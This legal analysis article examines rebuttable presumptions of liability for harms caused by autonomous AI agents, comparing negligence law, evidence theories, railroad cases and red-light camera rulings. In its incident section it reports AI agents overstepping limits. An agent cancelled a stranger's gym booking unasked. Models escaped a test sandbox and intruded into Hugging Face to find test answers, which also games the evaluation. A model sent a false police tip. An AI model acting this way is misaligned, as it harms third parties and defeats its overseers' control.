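# Rebuttable liability presumptions for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

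## The parties, the harms and what must be proved

A rebuttable liability presumption for AI agents is a rule under which a court treats a person or business as responsible for harm that an AI agent caused, unless they present enough evidence to the contrary. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or changing records, with little step-by-step human direction. The case for such a rule starts with the difficulty victims have in getting evidence. A business whose records an agent has altered may know exactly how much it lost but not who started the agent or what went wrong. Tort law, the body of law under which people sue over wrongs other than breaches of contract, normally requires the victim to prove both.

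Up to three parties are behind an agent. The developer builds the underlying AI model. The deployer puts the agent into operation, for its own use or for customers. The account holder is the person or business whose name is on the account the agent runs on. The victim is usually a stranger to all of them. The developer, deployer and account holder can settle by contract who bears which losses, but a victim who has no contract with any of them can rely only on tort law.

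In real cases, one company can fill all three roles, and some businesses fit none of them, such as the cloud providers that Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts among those who might share responsibility. Usage of "deploy" varies too. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, contrasts the companies that design AI systems with the people who "deploy" them, which puts a software vendor and its customer under one word. It is clearer to use "account holder" for a business that merely signs up for someone else's agent, and to keep "deployer" for whoever put the agent into service.

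### The elements of negligence

Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims, which are claims for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four things, each to the standard of "more likely than not".

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take reasonable care.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken.
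- **Causation.** The breach led to the harm. A defendant usually answers only for loss that would not have happened "but for" the breach, as the law firm Slaughter and May puts the English rule, and only if no intervening act broke the chain.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Injury and broken property qualify easily. Courts in England and in many American states are much more reluctant where the loss is purely financial.

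Before proving any of the four elements, a claimant must name the defendant. This is so easy in most cases that lawyers seldom list it as a step, but with AI agents it may be the hardest part.

### Three incidents in 2026

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, whose agent had exploited a gym's booking system. Andrew ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, on Anthropic's model Claude, and asked it to get him into a popular class. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, and the agent also cancelled the reservation of the person at the top. Andrew told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The fullest English-language retelling is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

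Accounts differ on the order of events, which matters for breach. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Andrew asks to move up the list and the agent then removes the stranger. The Next Web, following the ABC, puts the first removal before that request. If the request came first, Andrew asked for something that no legitimate feature of the system offered, which is how the security researcher Florian Roth read the episode, and a court might call that careless. If the removal came first, it is hard to identify anything careless Andrew did beyond running the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, wrote only that the removal served Andrew's request in a way he had not explicitly approved.

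The stranger probably knows none of this, since nobody appears to have contacted them. They would have seen only that their name had disappeared from a list. To sue, they would have to learn that an agent was involved, find out whose it was, and then choose a defendant. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to the ABC, named four candidates: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. The stranger would also have to prove damage, and a court would award little for a lost place in a queue for a gym class.

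Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had more at stake. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but it could not establish whose they were. Four days later, it still had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

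On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). The disclosure left one obvious defendant, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and account holder. OpenAI also supplied evidence on breach by acknowledging that it had run the models without the guardrails that might normally limit their ability to attack computers.

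Without that admission, Hugging Face would have had to build a case from traces on its own servers. It reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but that suspicion fitted several companies and could not prove a claim against any one of them. There was also more than one agent to trace. A follow-up investigation by the AI evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents carried out the attack, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI holds the records that would explain the agents' behaviour, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reported.

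The false police tip also came from a laboratory's own work. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026) covered one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

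Here too one company filled every role, and the police seem to have learned that from the company. A negligence claim by the city would be weak on damage, since a tip in a spam folder does almost no harm. It would be more troubling if a tip like this named a real person and detectives acted on it. That person would have a serious loss to prove, perhaps in defamation as well as negligence, but would have to find out who was behind an online form that nobody had filled in by hand.

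The victim does not seem to have traced the agent on its own in any of the three incidents. Andrew's story reached reporters, and the two laboratories disclosed what their models had done. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often attribution fails, because when nobody discloses the agent's role, the victim has an unexplained loss and there is no news story to count. The White House has since relied on disclosure. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on October 9 that they must report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, Eastland reported.

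### What the law provides now

American courts would most likely apply negligence law to harms like these. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. A claimant would therefore have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while the industry's norms are still forming, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what other careful firms do. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's acts, or on how careful a company has to be.

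Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less pessimistic about proof. Lior told Axios that a court can infer fault from the event itself. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, nobody needs to examine its software to see that something went wrong. The argument works in that case because running a red light is plainly a fault and there is a vehicle at the scene. It is harder to apply to a cancelled booking, which looks the same whether a customer, a clerk or somebody's AI agent cancelled it.

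The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, lets some victims sue for their losses and lets prosecutors bring charges. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the Act requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the Act would probably have prohibited what the models did in July if a person had done it, but no individual directed them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses a similar problem because its basic offence requires a person who intends to secure unauthorised access.

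Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in remarks quoted by Stanciuc that existing law might hold nobody liable even when an agent did something that would be criminal if a person had done it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do, and members of Congress have proposed bills of their own. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

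Weil's warning can describe two situations. In the first, everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did harm, so there is no negligence to find. In the second, somebody was careless, but the victim cannot prove who or how. A rebuttable presumption is meant for the second situation. It helps victims in the first only by accident, when a careful defendant lacks the evidence to show its care. Anyone who wants those victims paid routinely is arguing for strict liability.

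English lawyers sound more confident. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement in July 2026 on non-deliberate AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. The panel concluded that existing law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It considers a developer "and/or" deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much would depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised.

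The Taskforce took a different view of misuse. It thought a developer or deployer was unlikely to be liable when a bad actor used an AI system to cause harm, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise. Liability therefore depends heavily on whether the agent acted autonomously or someone told it to do harm, which an outside victim may be unable to tell.

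English law gives claimants some help with proving causation. Courts may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage instead of applying the but-for test, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes. They can also apply the *Fairchild* exception, which comes from a 2002 decision in which the House of Lords allowed workers with an asbestos cancer to recover from negligent employers without proving whose asbestos had caused the disease. Judges have kept that exception narrow. It also requires claimants to identify the defendants and prove that they were careless, which the victim of an AI agent may be unable to do.

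The statement is confident but non-binding, and courts have decided few cases on AI harm against which to test it. Its central sentence, despite the "unless", is a forecast of how cases would come out, not a presumption with a defence attached. In an ordinary English negligence claim, the claimant must still prove that the harm was foreseeable. That may be getting easier. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance, because the Hugging Face intrusion drew worldwide attention.

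### The dental practice and its neighbour

An invented case illustrates these difficulties. A dental practice uses a scheduling agent that it bought from a vendor, which built the agent on an AI laboratory's model. One week the agent cancels bookings at a neighbouring clinic, and the clinic loses $40,000. Suppose the clinic's booking records link the cancellations to an account in the dental practice's name. The records show which bookings disappeared and when, but not why.

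Several explanations are possible. Someone at the practice may have told the agent to take business from the clinic, or given it an innocent instruction that it carried out in a harmful way. The vendor may have left it able to change bookings that did not belong to its customer. The model may be prone to such shortcuts, and the laboratory may have missed this in testing, or found it and released the model anyway. An outsider may have gained access to the account. Each explanation suggests a different defendant and a different kind of carelessness.

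| Party | Role | What the clinic might have to prove | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental practice | Account holder | It gave a careless instruction, or access the agent did not need | Messages and settings in the practice's account |
| Vendor | Deployer | It sold an agent without adequate limits or checks on what it could change | The vendor's design documents, tests and activity logs |
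| Laboratory | Developer | It released the model without reasonable testing or safeguards | The laboratory's test results and internal reports |

The clinic holds none of this material. In an American lawsuit, it could demand documents through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But it generally reaches discovery only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make its claim plausible, and it may not reach it if it cannot say what the practice, the vendor or the laboratory did wrong. Experts who can interpret an agent's logs also cost money, and $40,000 would pay for only a few.

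Even if the clinic found its evidence, a negligence claim might fail outright because its loss is purely financial and the law restricts recovery for such losses. A presumption about who directed the agent or who was careless would not remove that obstacle, and the example assumes that the clinic has overcome it. If the clinic's booking system let outsiders cancel appointments freely, a defendant could also plead contributory negligence. In English law, this reduces damages to reflect the claimant's share of responsibility but, as Pinsent Masons reports, never eliminates them. If a court held the clinic one-quarter responsible, it would award the clinic $30,000.

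The clinic might sue the dental practice, the only party it can identify. If the practice replies that it told the agent to fill gaps in its own diary and knows nothing more, the clinic has no evidence to contradict this and loses under the ordinary rules.

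## How a presumption shifts the burden of proof

A rebuttable presumption would let the clinic win without knowing what happened inside the dental practice. Suppose a state passes a statute on harms caused by AI agents. If a claimant proves that the agent ran on the defendant's account, the court must presume that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Lawyers call the link to the account the "basic fact" and the carelessness the "presumed fact."

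The clinic must first prove the basic fact to the usual standard of more likely than not. Its booking records, which tie the cancellations to the practice's account, may be enough. The practice can challenge this evidence, for example by showing that somebody else opened the account in its name. If it succeeds, the presumption never arises. Otherwise, the court treats the presumed fact as true until the practice offers evidence about its own conduct, such as the instructions it gave the agent and the access it allowed. If it offers none, it loses on carelessness and causation. The clinic must still prove its $40,000 loss and that the practice owed it a duty of care, because this presumption covers neither.

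"Burden of proof" covers two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point or lose on it. Section 550 of the California Evidence Code places this burden on the party that would lose the point if no one offered more evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court to the required standard. A rebuttable presumption always shifts the burden of production. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether it should also shift the burden of persuasion.

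Legislatures and courts may create a presumption because the presumed fact is likely once the basic fact is proved, or because the opponent holds the evidence. Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, rely on both reasons. They want courts to presume a malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and is used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor, which is best able to explain the system, could then rebut the presumption. Their main concern is discrimination, for example in hiring, and the presumption might not cover a business that lost bookings because of a scheduling agent.

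### Inferences, conclusive presumptions and strict liability

A presumption is stronger than a permitted inference. If the law only permits an inference, a jury may conclude from the account records that the practice was careless, but it may also decline to, even if the practice offers no evidence. Under a presumption, the jury must reach that conclusion as long as the practice offers no evidence.

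No evidence can displace an irrebuttable, or conclusive, presumption. Section 601 of the California Evidence Code (1965) lists conclusive presumptions beside rebuttable ones, but the North Dakota Courts' commentary on that state's evidence rules calls them "not presumptions at all". The commentary's view is more convincing, because a statute that conclusively presumes every account holder to be careless has the same effect as one that makes every account holder pay, and the second statute is easier to understand.

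Strict liability produces that result openly, by making carelessness irrelevant to the claim. The practice could prove that it had chosen, configured and supervised the agent impeccably and still owe the clinic $40,000. It could dispute only the other elements of the claim, such as whether the agent had caused the loss. Under a rebuttable presumption, the practice would not have to pay if it proved that it had taken care.

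### Thayer and Morgan

The American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer, whose treatise on evidence appeared in 1898, gave his name to the weaker theory of presumptions, under which a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Lawyers also call it the "bursting bubble" theory because the presumption disappears once the opponent offers evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue. This happens even if the jury does not believe the evidence, and the jury then decides the question as if there had never been a presumption. If the practice's office manager testified to giving the agent a sensible instruction and limited access, that would probably be enough to remove the presumption, and the clinic would again have to prove carelessness.

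Edmund Morgan, a later evidence scholar, thought this gave presumptions too little effect. In his view, the burden of persuasion also shifts, so the practice has to convince the jury that it was not careless. The argument is that lawmakers create presumptions for the same reasons of fairness, policy and probability that lead them to put the burden of proof on one side, and those reasons still apply after the office manager has testified.

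Thayer's theory fits better if the aim is only to get evidence from the party that has it, since that aim is met once the evidence is in court. The fit is still imperfect for AI agents, because the practice could end the presumption with the manager's testimony alone, and the clinic would then have to obtain the agent's logs through discovery.

Federal law largely follows Thayer. Under *Rule 301*, the opponent must produce evidence to rebut the presumption, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. According to the committee notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, its drafters proposed Morgan's theory, and the Supreme Court sent the rule to Congress in that form. The House considered Morgan's rule too strong and Thayer's too weak, and voted for a compromise in which the presumption itself counted as evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that this would confuse juries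 and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule "after 93 troublesome years". Congress adopted the Senate's version in 1975.

According to the notes, a presumption also gets the claimant past a motion to dismiss made at the end of the claimant's evidence. If the defendant then offers nothing to contradict the presumed fact, the judge tells jurors that they may presume it once they have found the basic fact. If the defendant does offer enough contrary evidence to end the presumption, the judge may still tell jurors that they may infer the fact, but not that they may presume it. Rule 301 does not specify how much evidence is enough, but according to the treatise chapter *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, courts require enough for a reasonable jury to find the presumed fact untrue.

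Federal Rule 301 would probably not govern the clinic's case, even in a federal court. Negligence is a matter of state law, and under Rule 302 state law decides what a presumption does to a state-law claim. States differ on this. Minnesota's *Rule 301* shifts only the burden of production, while North Dakota follows Morgan's version. Congress could also choose Morgan's version in a federal statute on AI agents, because federal Rule 301 applies only where no federal statute provides otherwise.

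California uses both theories. Under section 604 of its Evidence Code, a presumption that affects the burden of producing evidence works as Thayer proposed. Under section 606 (1965), a presumption that affects the burden of proof works as Morgan proposed. Section 605 reserves this stronger kind for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond deciding the case, such as the stability of titles to property. An AI presumption could be either kind. Section 604 would fit if legislators wanted only to make account holders produce their records, but they could justify using section 606 if they wanted to protect the public or encourage closer supervision of agents. It would help to specify the choice in the statute, since a court would otherwise have to guess the legislators' purpose.

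### The dental practice in numbers

Without a presumption, the clinic must show, on all the evidence, a more than 50% chance that the practice's carelessness caused its loss. If the burden of persuasion moves to the practice on the balance of probabilities, the practice must show a more than 50% chance that its carelessness did not cause the loss.

A legislature can also set a higher standard for rebuttal. For example, California presumes that whoever holds legal title to property is also its full beneficial owner, and under section 662 of the California Evidence Code (2007 edition) an opponent can rebut this only by "clear and convincing proof". The section gives no percentage, but if 75% is a rough figure, the practice would have to show that the chance it was to blame is no more than 25%.

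| Evidence on the practice's carelessness | No presumption | Thayer | Morgan, balance of probabilities | Morgan, clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice offers nothing | Practice wins | Clinic wins | Clinic wins | Clinic wins |
| 20% likely | Practice wins | Practice wins | Practice wins | Practice wins |
| 40% likely | Practice wins | Practice wins | Practice wins | Clinic wins |
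| Exactly 50% | Practice wins | Practice wins | Clinic wins | Clinic wins |
| 60% likely | Clinic wins | Clinic wins | Clinic wins | Clinic wins |

The presumptions make the largest difference in the first row, where the clinic has only its booking records as evidence. It gets nothing under the ordinary rules and $40,000 under any of the presumptions. Once the practice has given evidence and the jury has settled on a probability, the Thayer and Morgan rules, which have been debated for a century, give different results only if that probability is exactly 50%.

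The table understates the difference between Thayer's and Morgan's rules because it assumes that the jury can settle on a probability. Suppose the office manager testifies for the practice and the jury believes none of it. Under Thayer's rule, the testimony still removes the presumption, so the clinic loses unless the jury can infer carelessness from the account records. Under Morgan's rule, the clinic wins because the practice has not persuaded the jury. Morgan's rule therefore helps claimants most when defendants give thin or implausible explanations.

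Raising the standard of rebuttal changes the outcome more often. If there is a 40% chance that the practice was to blame, it wins under Morgan's ordinary rule because there is a 60% chance that it was not. It loses under the clear-and-convincing standard because 60% is less than the required 75%. The practice likewise goes from winning to losing in every case where the chance that it was to blame is between 25% and 50%.

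The higher standard would produce more wrong results in cases like these. If each of a hundred cases has a 40% chance that the practice was to blame, the practice would be to blame in forty. The ordinary standard would hold none of the hundred practices liable, which would be wrong in those forty cases. The higher standard would hold all of them liable, which would be wrong in the other sixty, and those sixty practices would pay $2.4 million in total. A legislature might still choose the higher standard if it thought that leaving a victim uncompensated was a worse mistake than making a blameless practice pay.

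Silence can also be innocent, as when the practice wants to answer but has no logs because the vendor never kept any. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes treating inadequate or selectively retained logs as evidence of a design defect, and argues that they can shift the burden to the party best placed to preserve the record. The vendor would then bear the consequences if it controlled the logging, whereas a presumption based on the account would put them on the practice, at least at first.

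### When the accident is the evidence

Courts can already infer carelessness from an accident, without direct proof, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window and struck a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not explain how it fell, but barrels do not ordinarily fall out of windows when people handle them carefully.

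In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes res ipsa loquitur as a presumption that shifts the burden of proof to the defendant when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence by someone in the defendant's position. Many American courts give the doctrine less force and treat it as a permitted inference. Under California's res ipsa loquitur provision (California Code, 2010 edition), the jury must still find it more probable than not that the defendant's negligence caused the accident, and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant.

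The doctrine has already helped claimants who could not explain a software failure. Dickinson points to the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, where a federal court in California let the claims go ahead in 2013 although the claimants' expert could not identify a precise software bug with certainty. Dickinson sees this as a reason to leave AI to the common law rather than pass a new statute.

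Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) makes a similar case, starting from a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car from General Motors' Cruise began to change lanes, returned to its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued, alleging that the car had driven negligently. Casey argues that nobody needs to find a faulty line of code in such a case, because modern machines log their accidents in enough detail to show who was at fault. This is persuasive for a claimant who can get the logs, but it helps the clinic less because the clinic may not get as far as discovery.

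Lior's red-light example, which Axios reported, uses the same reasoning. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, connects this reasoning to foreseeability. A company may know that AI systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, yet be unable to predict what a particular system will do. Lior argues that having foreseen the general kind of failure should be enough. Otherwise companies could escape liability by arguing that their own products are unpredictable.

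Lior also concedes that ordinary negligence is, for now, a poor measure of liability for AI, because there is no agreement on what precautions to take or how likely and severe the harms are. This makes it harder to infer carelessness from cancelled bookings, since a court needs some reason to think that carefully managed agents seldom cancel other people's bookings. Courts can draw on common experience when a barrel falls, but they have little comparable experience with agents. They are gaining it slowly because most AI tort disputes settle before a judge decides them, as Lior told Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025).

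Res ipsa loquitur has another weakness in the clinic's case. The flour dealer ran the premises that the barrel fell from, so an inference of carelessness pointed to the dealer. The cancelled bookings might show that somebody was careless, but not whether it was the practice, the vendor or the laboratory. A statute can resolve this by applying the presumption to the account holder, but only within constitutional limits.

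### Two railroad cases

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law. Railroads relied on it a century ago to challenge statutes that presumed them negligent.

In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad Company v. Turnipseed* (1910), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld one of these statutes. Ray Hicks, the foreman of a track repair crew in Mississippi, was standing beside the line to let a train pass when it derailed and a car fell on him, killing him. Under the state's statute, proof that a moving train had caused an injury was enough to establish the railroad's negligence unless the railroad produced evidence to the contrary. The Court required "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and a fair opportunity for the railroad to defend itself. The statute met both requirements because it was reasonable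 to infer from a derailment that somebody had been careless with the track or the train, and because the presumption ended as soon as the railroad produced contrary evidence.

Nineteen years later, in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Georgia statute. A train had hit a truck at a level crossing and killed the driver, and his widow, Mary Henderson, sued the railroad. She offered some evidence that the crossing was dangerous but none for her other allegations, including that the engineer was practically blind. The railroad offered a good deal of evidence that it had been careful. The trial judge told the jury to presume the railroad negligent in every respect she had alleged unless it proved ordinary care, and the jury found for her.

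The Court objected to presuming from the collision alone that the railroad was negligent, because a collision at a crossing may be the fault of the railroad, the driver, both or neither. The presumption also supported contradictory allegations, since Henderson claimed both that the engineer could not see the truck in time and that the crew saw it and failed to stop.

The Court also objected to the strength of Georgia's presumption. Mississippi's presumption vanished once the railroad produced contrary evidence, much as Thayer proposed. In Georgia, the jury could weigh the presumption against the testimony of the railroad's witnesses, and the presumption prevailed unless that testimony outweighed it. The Court distinguished *Turnipseed* on this ground.

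If that second objection still held, a state might be unable to adopt Morgan's rule at all. The committee that drafted Rule 301 thought the objection no longer held. It cited *Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), in which the Supreme Court applied a North Dakota presumption that put the burden of proving suicide on a life insurer. It also observed that Georgia could have avoided the logical problem by making railroads liable for injuries their trains caused unless they proved reasonable care. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had reasoned similarly in *Ferry v. Ramsey* (1928), a case on the liability of bank directors. He argued that if a state could have made the directors liable in every case, it could impose a presumption, which is milder. Courts are stricter about presumptions in criminal cases.

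The drafters' view makes a civil presumption against account holders look defensible, particularly if a legislature writes it as liability with a defence of reasonable care. The rational-connection test is still useful for checking which facts should trigger the presumption. An agent on the practice's account can reasonably be presumed to have been working for the practice, but it is harder to presume that the practice was careless, because cancelled bookings, like a collision at a crossing, can have several explanations. A legislature could strengthen the connection, and bring the case closer to a derailment, by also requiring proof that the agent had changed records it had no permission to change.

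The requirement of a fair opportunity to rebut may cause more trouble. The practice can testify about its own instructions, but it does not have the vendor's or the laboratory's records. If the statute also required the practice to disprove carelessness by those companies, and they refused to hand over their records, the practice could argue that it had no fair chance to defend itself.

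## Red-light cameras and the presumption against vehicle owners

American judges have disagreed for years about a presumption similar to the one against the dental practice. A red-light camera photographs a car's number plate, but the picture may not show who is driving. The city looks up the plate in the vehicle register and fines the owner, who must pay unless a defence applies. In some cities, an owner who had lent the car to a friend can avoid the fine by swearing that they did so. In others, the owner must also name the friend, and in Chicago the owner must pay even if the friend was driving.

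A license plate links a car to a registered person, as the account does for the agent in the clinic's case. The city can prove which car went through the light, and the clinic can prove which account the agent ran on, but neither can easily prove what the registered person did.

### How a camera ticket works

Section 316.0083 of the Florida Statutes, *Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Program; administration; report* (Florida Senate, 2025), sets out the state's procedure. The city or county must mail the registered owner a notice within 30 days of the violation. The owner then has 60 days to pay a $158 penalty, request a hearing or send in an affidavit (a sworn written statement). An owner who does none of these receives a formal traffic citation. At a hearing, the owner can dispute the violation before a local hearing officer, who may add up to $250 in costs if the owner loses.

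Under the statute, the owner does not have to pay in several cases, such as when the car was making way for an ambulance or a police officer had already ticketed the driver. An owner who says that somebody else had the car must give that person's name, address and date of birth in an affidavit, along with their driving licence number if the owner knows it. The city can then send a notice to the named person and use the affidavit as evidence that they had the car. If a thief had the car, the owner must attach the police report.

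The statute is less clear about what it presumes. One passage provides that the images raise a rebuttable presumption that the car ran the light, which does not cover who was driving. Another describes the images as a rebuttable presumption "against the owner". A third makes the owner "responsible and liable" unless one of the exemptions applies, and a court could enforce that without presuming anything about who drove.

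### The rule in Sandstrom

Criminal law restricts presumptions far more tightly than civil law does. The leading case is *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied having done it purposely or knowingly, which the prosecution had to prove. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because jurors might have thought this instruction required them to find intent, or required Sandstrom to disprove it. The Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and a presumption cannot relieve it of that burden.

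In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985) the Court applied the same rule to an instruction that expressly allowed the defendant to rebut the presumption. A judge can still tell jurors that they may draw an inference, as long as it is reasonable.

If running a red light is a crime and being the driver is one of its elements, a city cannot make owners prove that they were not driving. Cities have tried to avoid this rule by making the penalty civil, by punishing ownership of the car instead of driving it, and by arguing that the presumption is only a permitted inference.

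### Missouri's 2015 rulings

St. Louis authorised its cameras in 2005 through an ordinance that presumed the owner was the driver. According to the case summary on Midpage (2015), the police sent notices with a $100 fine and did not try to find out who had been driving. Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond, who had each received notices, sued to have the ordinance declared invalid. The city dropped its prosecutions of both women, but the trial court still ruled for them and barred the city from enforcing the ordinance.

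The Supreme Court of Missouri agreed in *Sarah Tupper, et al. v. City of St. Louis, et al* (2015), by a vote of 6–1 according to KRCU Public Radio's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down red-light cameras in St. Louis* (2015). The majority held the ordinance unconstitutional because its presumption "improperly shifts the burden of persuasion onto the defendant", as quoted in The Missouri Times' *High court knocks down red light cameras*. Owners had to convince the court that they had not been driving, when the city should have had to prove that they had.

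St. Louis had in effect adopted Morgan's kind of presumption, which shifts the burden of persuasion. The ruling does not obviously extend to a law under which owners must offer some evidence and the city must then prove who drove.

The City of St. Louis took the decision as a call for better photographs. According to the subheading of its announcement, *Missouri Supreme Court Deems St. Louis Red Light Safety Camera Ordinance Invalid* (2015), the court had suggested photographs to prove the driver's identity. A photograph of the driver's face would remove the need for a presumption.

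The court also ruled that day on Moline Acres, a St. Louis suburb that used cameras to catch speeding. A Missouri survey response published by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, describes both the speed-camera and red-light rulings as finding the local ordinances unconstitutional. The Kansas City and St. Peters ordinances had a different problem. Johnson (2015) explains in *Red-Light Cameras Hit Road Bump in Missouri Court Ruling* that both cities treated violations like parking tickets and imposed no licence points, although state law required points for running a red light.

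A penalty without points looks more civil, so it is easier to defend against a complaint about burden-shifting, but Missouri cities could not impose one without breaking state law. Only the state legislature could have removed that conflict. The survey return lists one Missouri city that still had red-light cameras after the rulings, Hannibal, which had them at four intersections.

### The Broward County order

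On March 3, 2026, Judge Steven P. DeLuca of the Broward County Court in Florida dismissed a ticket that the city of Sunrise had issued to Kayla Erin McFadden. A camera had recorded a car registered to her entering an intersection after the light turned red. Her lawyer, Bret Lusskin, argued that the state had to prove who committed the violation.

DeLuca agreed. The order describes camera cases as "quasi-criminal" because, Carscoops reports, they can end in a financial penalty, a formal finding of guilt and consequences for a driver's record. DeLuca concluded that the state must therefore prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, including the driver's identity. The statute instead "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", according to the order as quoted in Mid Bay News' *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida*.

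DeLuca also objected that the cameras bypass Florida's licence-points system, which exists to identify dangerous drivers. An owner who pays the $158 promptly usually gets no points, so a habitual red-light runner can keep paying. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but the absence of points makes the penalty milder, which weakens the claim that the proceedings are quasi-criminal. That claim is stronger for owners who do not pay promptly, because their notice can become a traffic citation, and ignoring a court's requirements on a citation can eventually lead to a misdemeanour charge.

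The order could also be overturned on the statute's wording. DeLuca read the statute as presuming that the owner committed the violation. An appeal court could instead rely on the passage that makes the owner "responsible and liable" and treat the borrowed-car exemption as a defence. The driver's identity would then not be an element of the violation. DeLuca had previously been more receptive to cameras. In August 2011, Claims Journal (2011) reported that DeLuca had rejected constitutional objections to them, including one based on due process.

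An order from a county court, the lowest trial court in Florida, decides only the case before it. Gene Nichols, a defence lawyer quoted in News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law*, said enforcement around Jacksonville would change only if a district court of appeal upheld the ruling or a higher court ruled for the whole state. Under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Pardo v. State* (1992), a district court's ruling binds trial judges throughout Florida unless another district court has disagreed. Lusskin said an appeal would probably go to the Fourth District Court of Appeal and could take about a year. No report of an appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

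At a hearing in Kissimmee, in another county, defence lawyers asked for more time to see how the order might affect their clients' tickets, WFTV reported. Some years earlier, a Pasco County judge had accepted a similar argument from Thomas Filippone, a former insurance lawyer, as ABA Journal's *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket* reports. The cameras kept operating after that ruling too.

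Local governments have continued to use red-light cameras. In June 2026, Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously to keep theirs for another ten years (Lindsay, 2026, *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years*). Orlando issued 60,000 citations between July 2025 and June 2026 and collected about $7 million (Rodriguez and Holmes, 2026, *Orlando considers extending red light camera program through 2027*).

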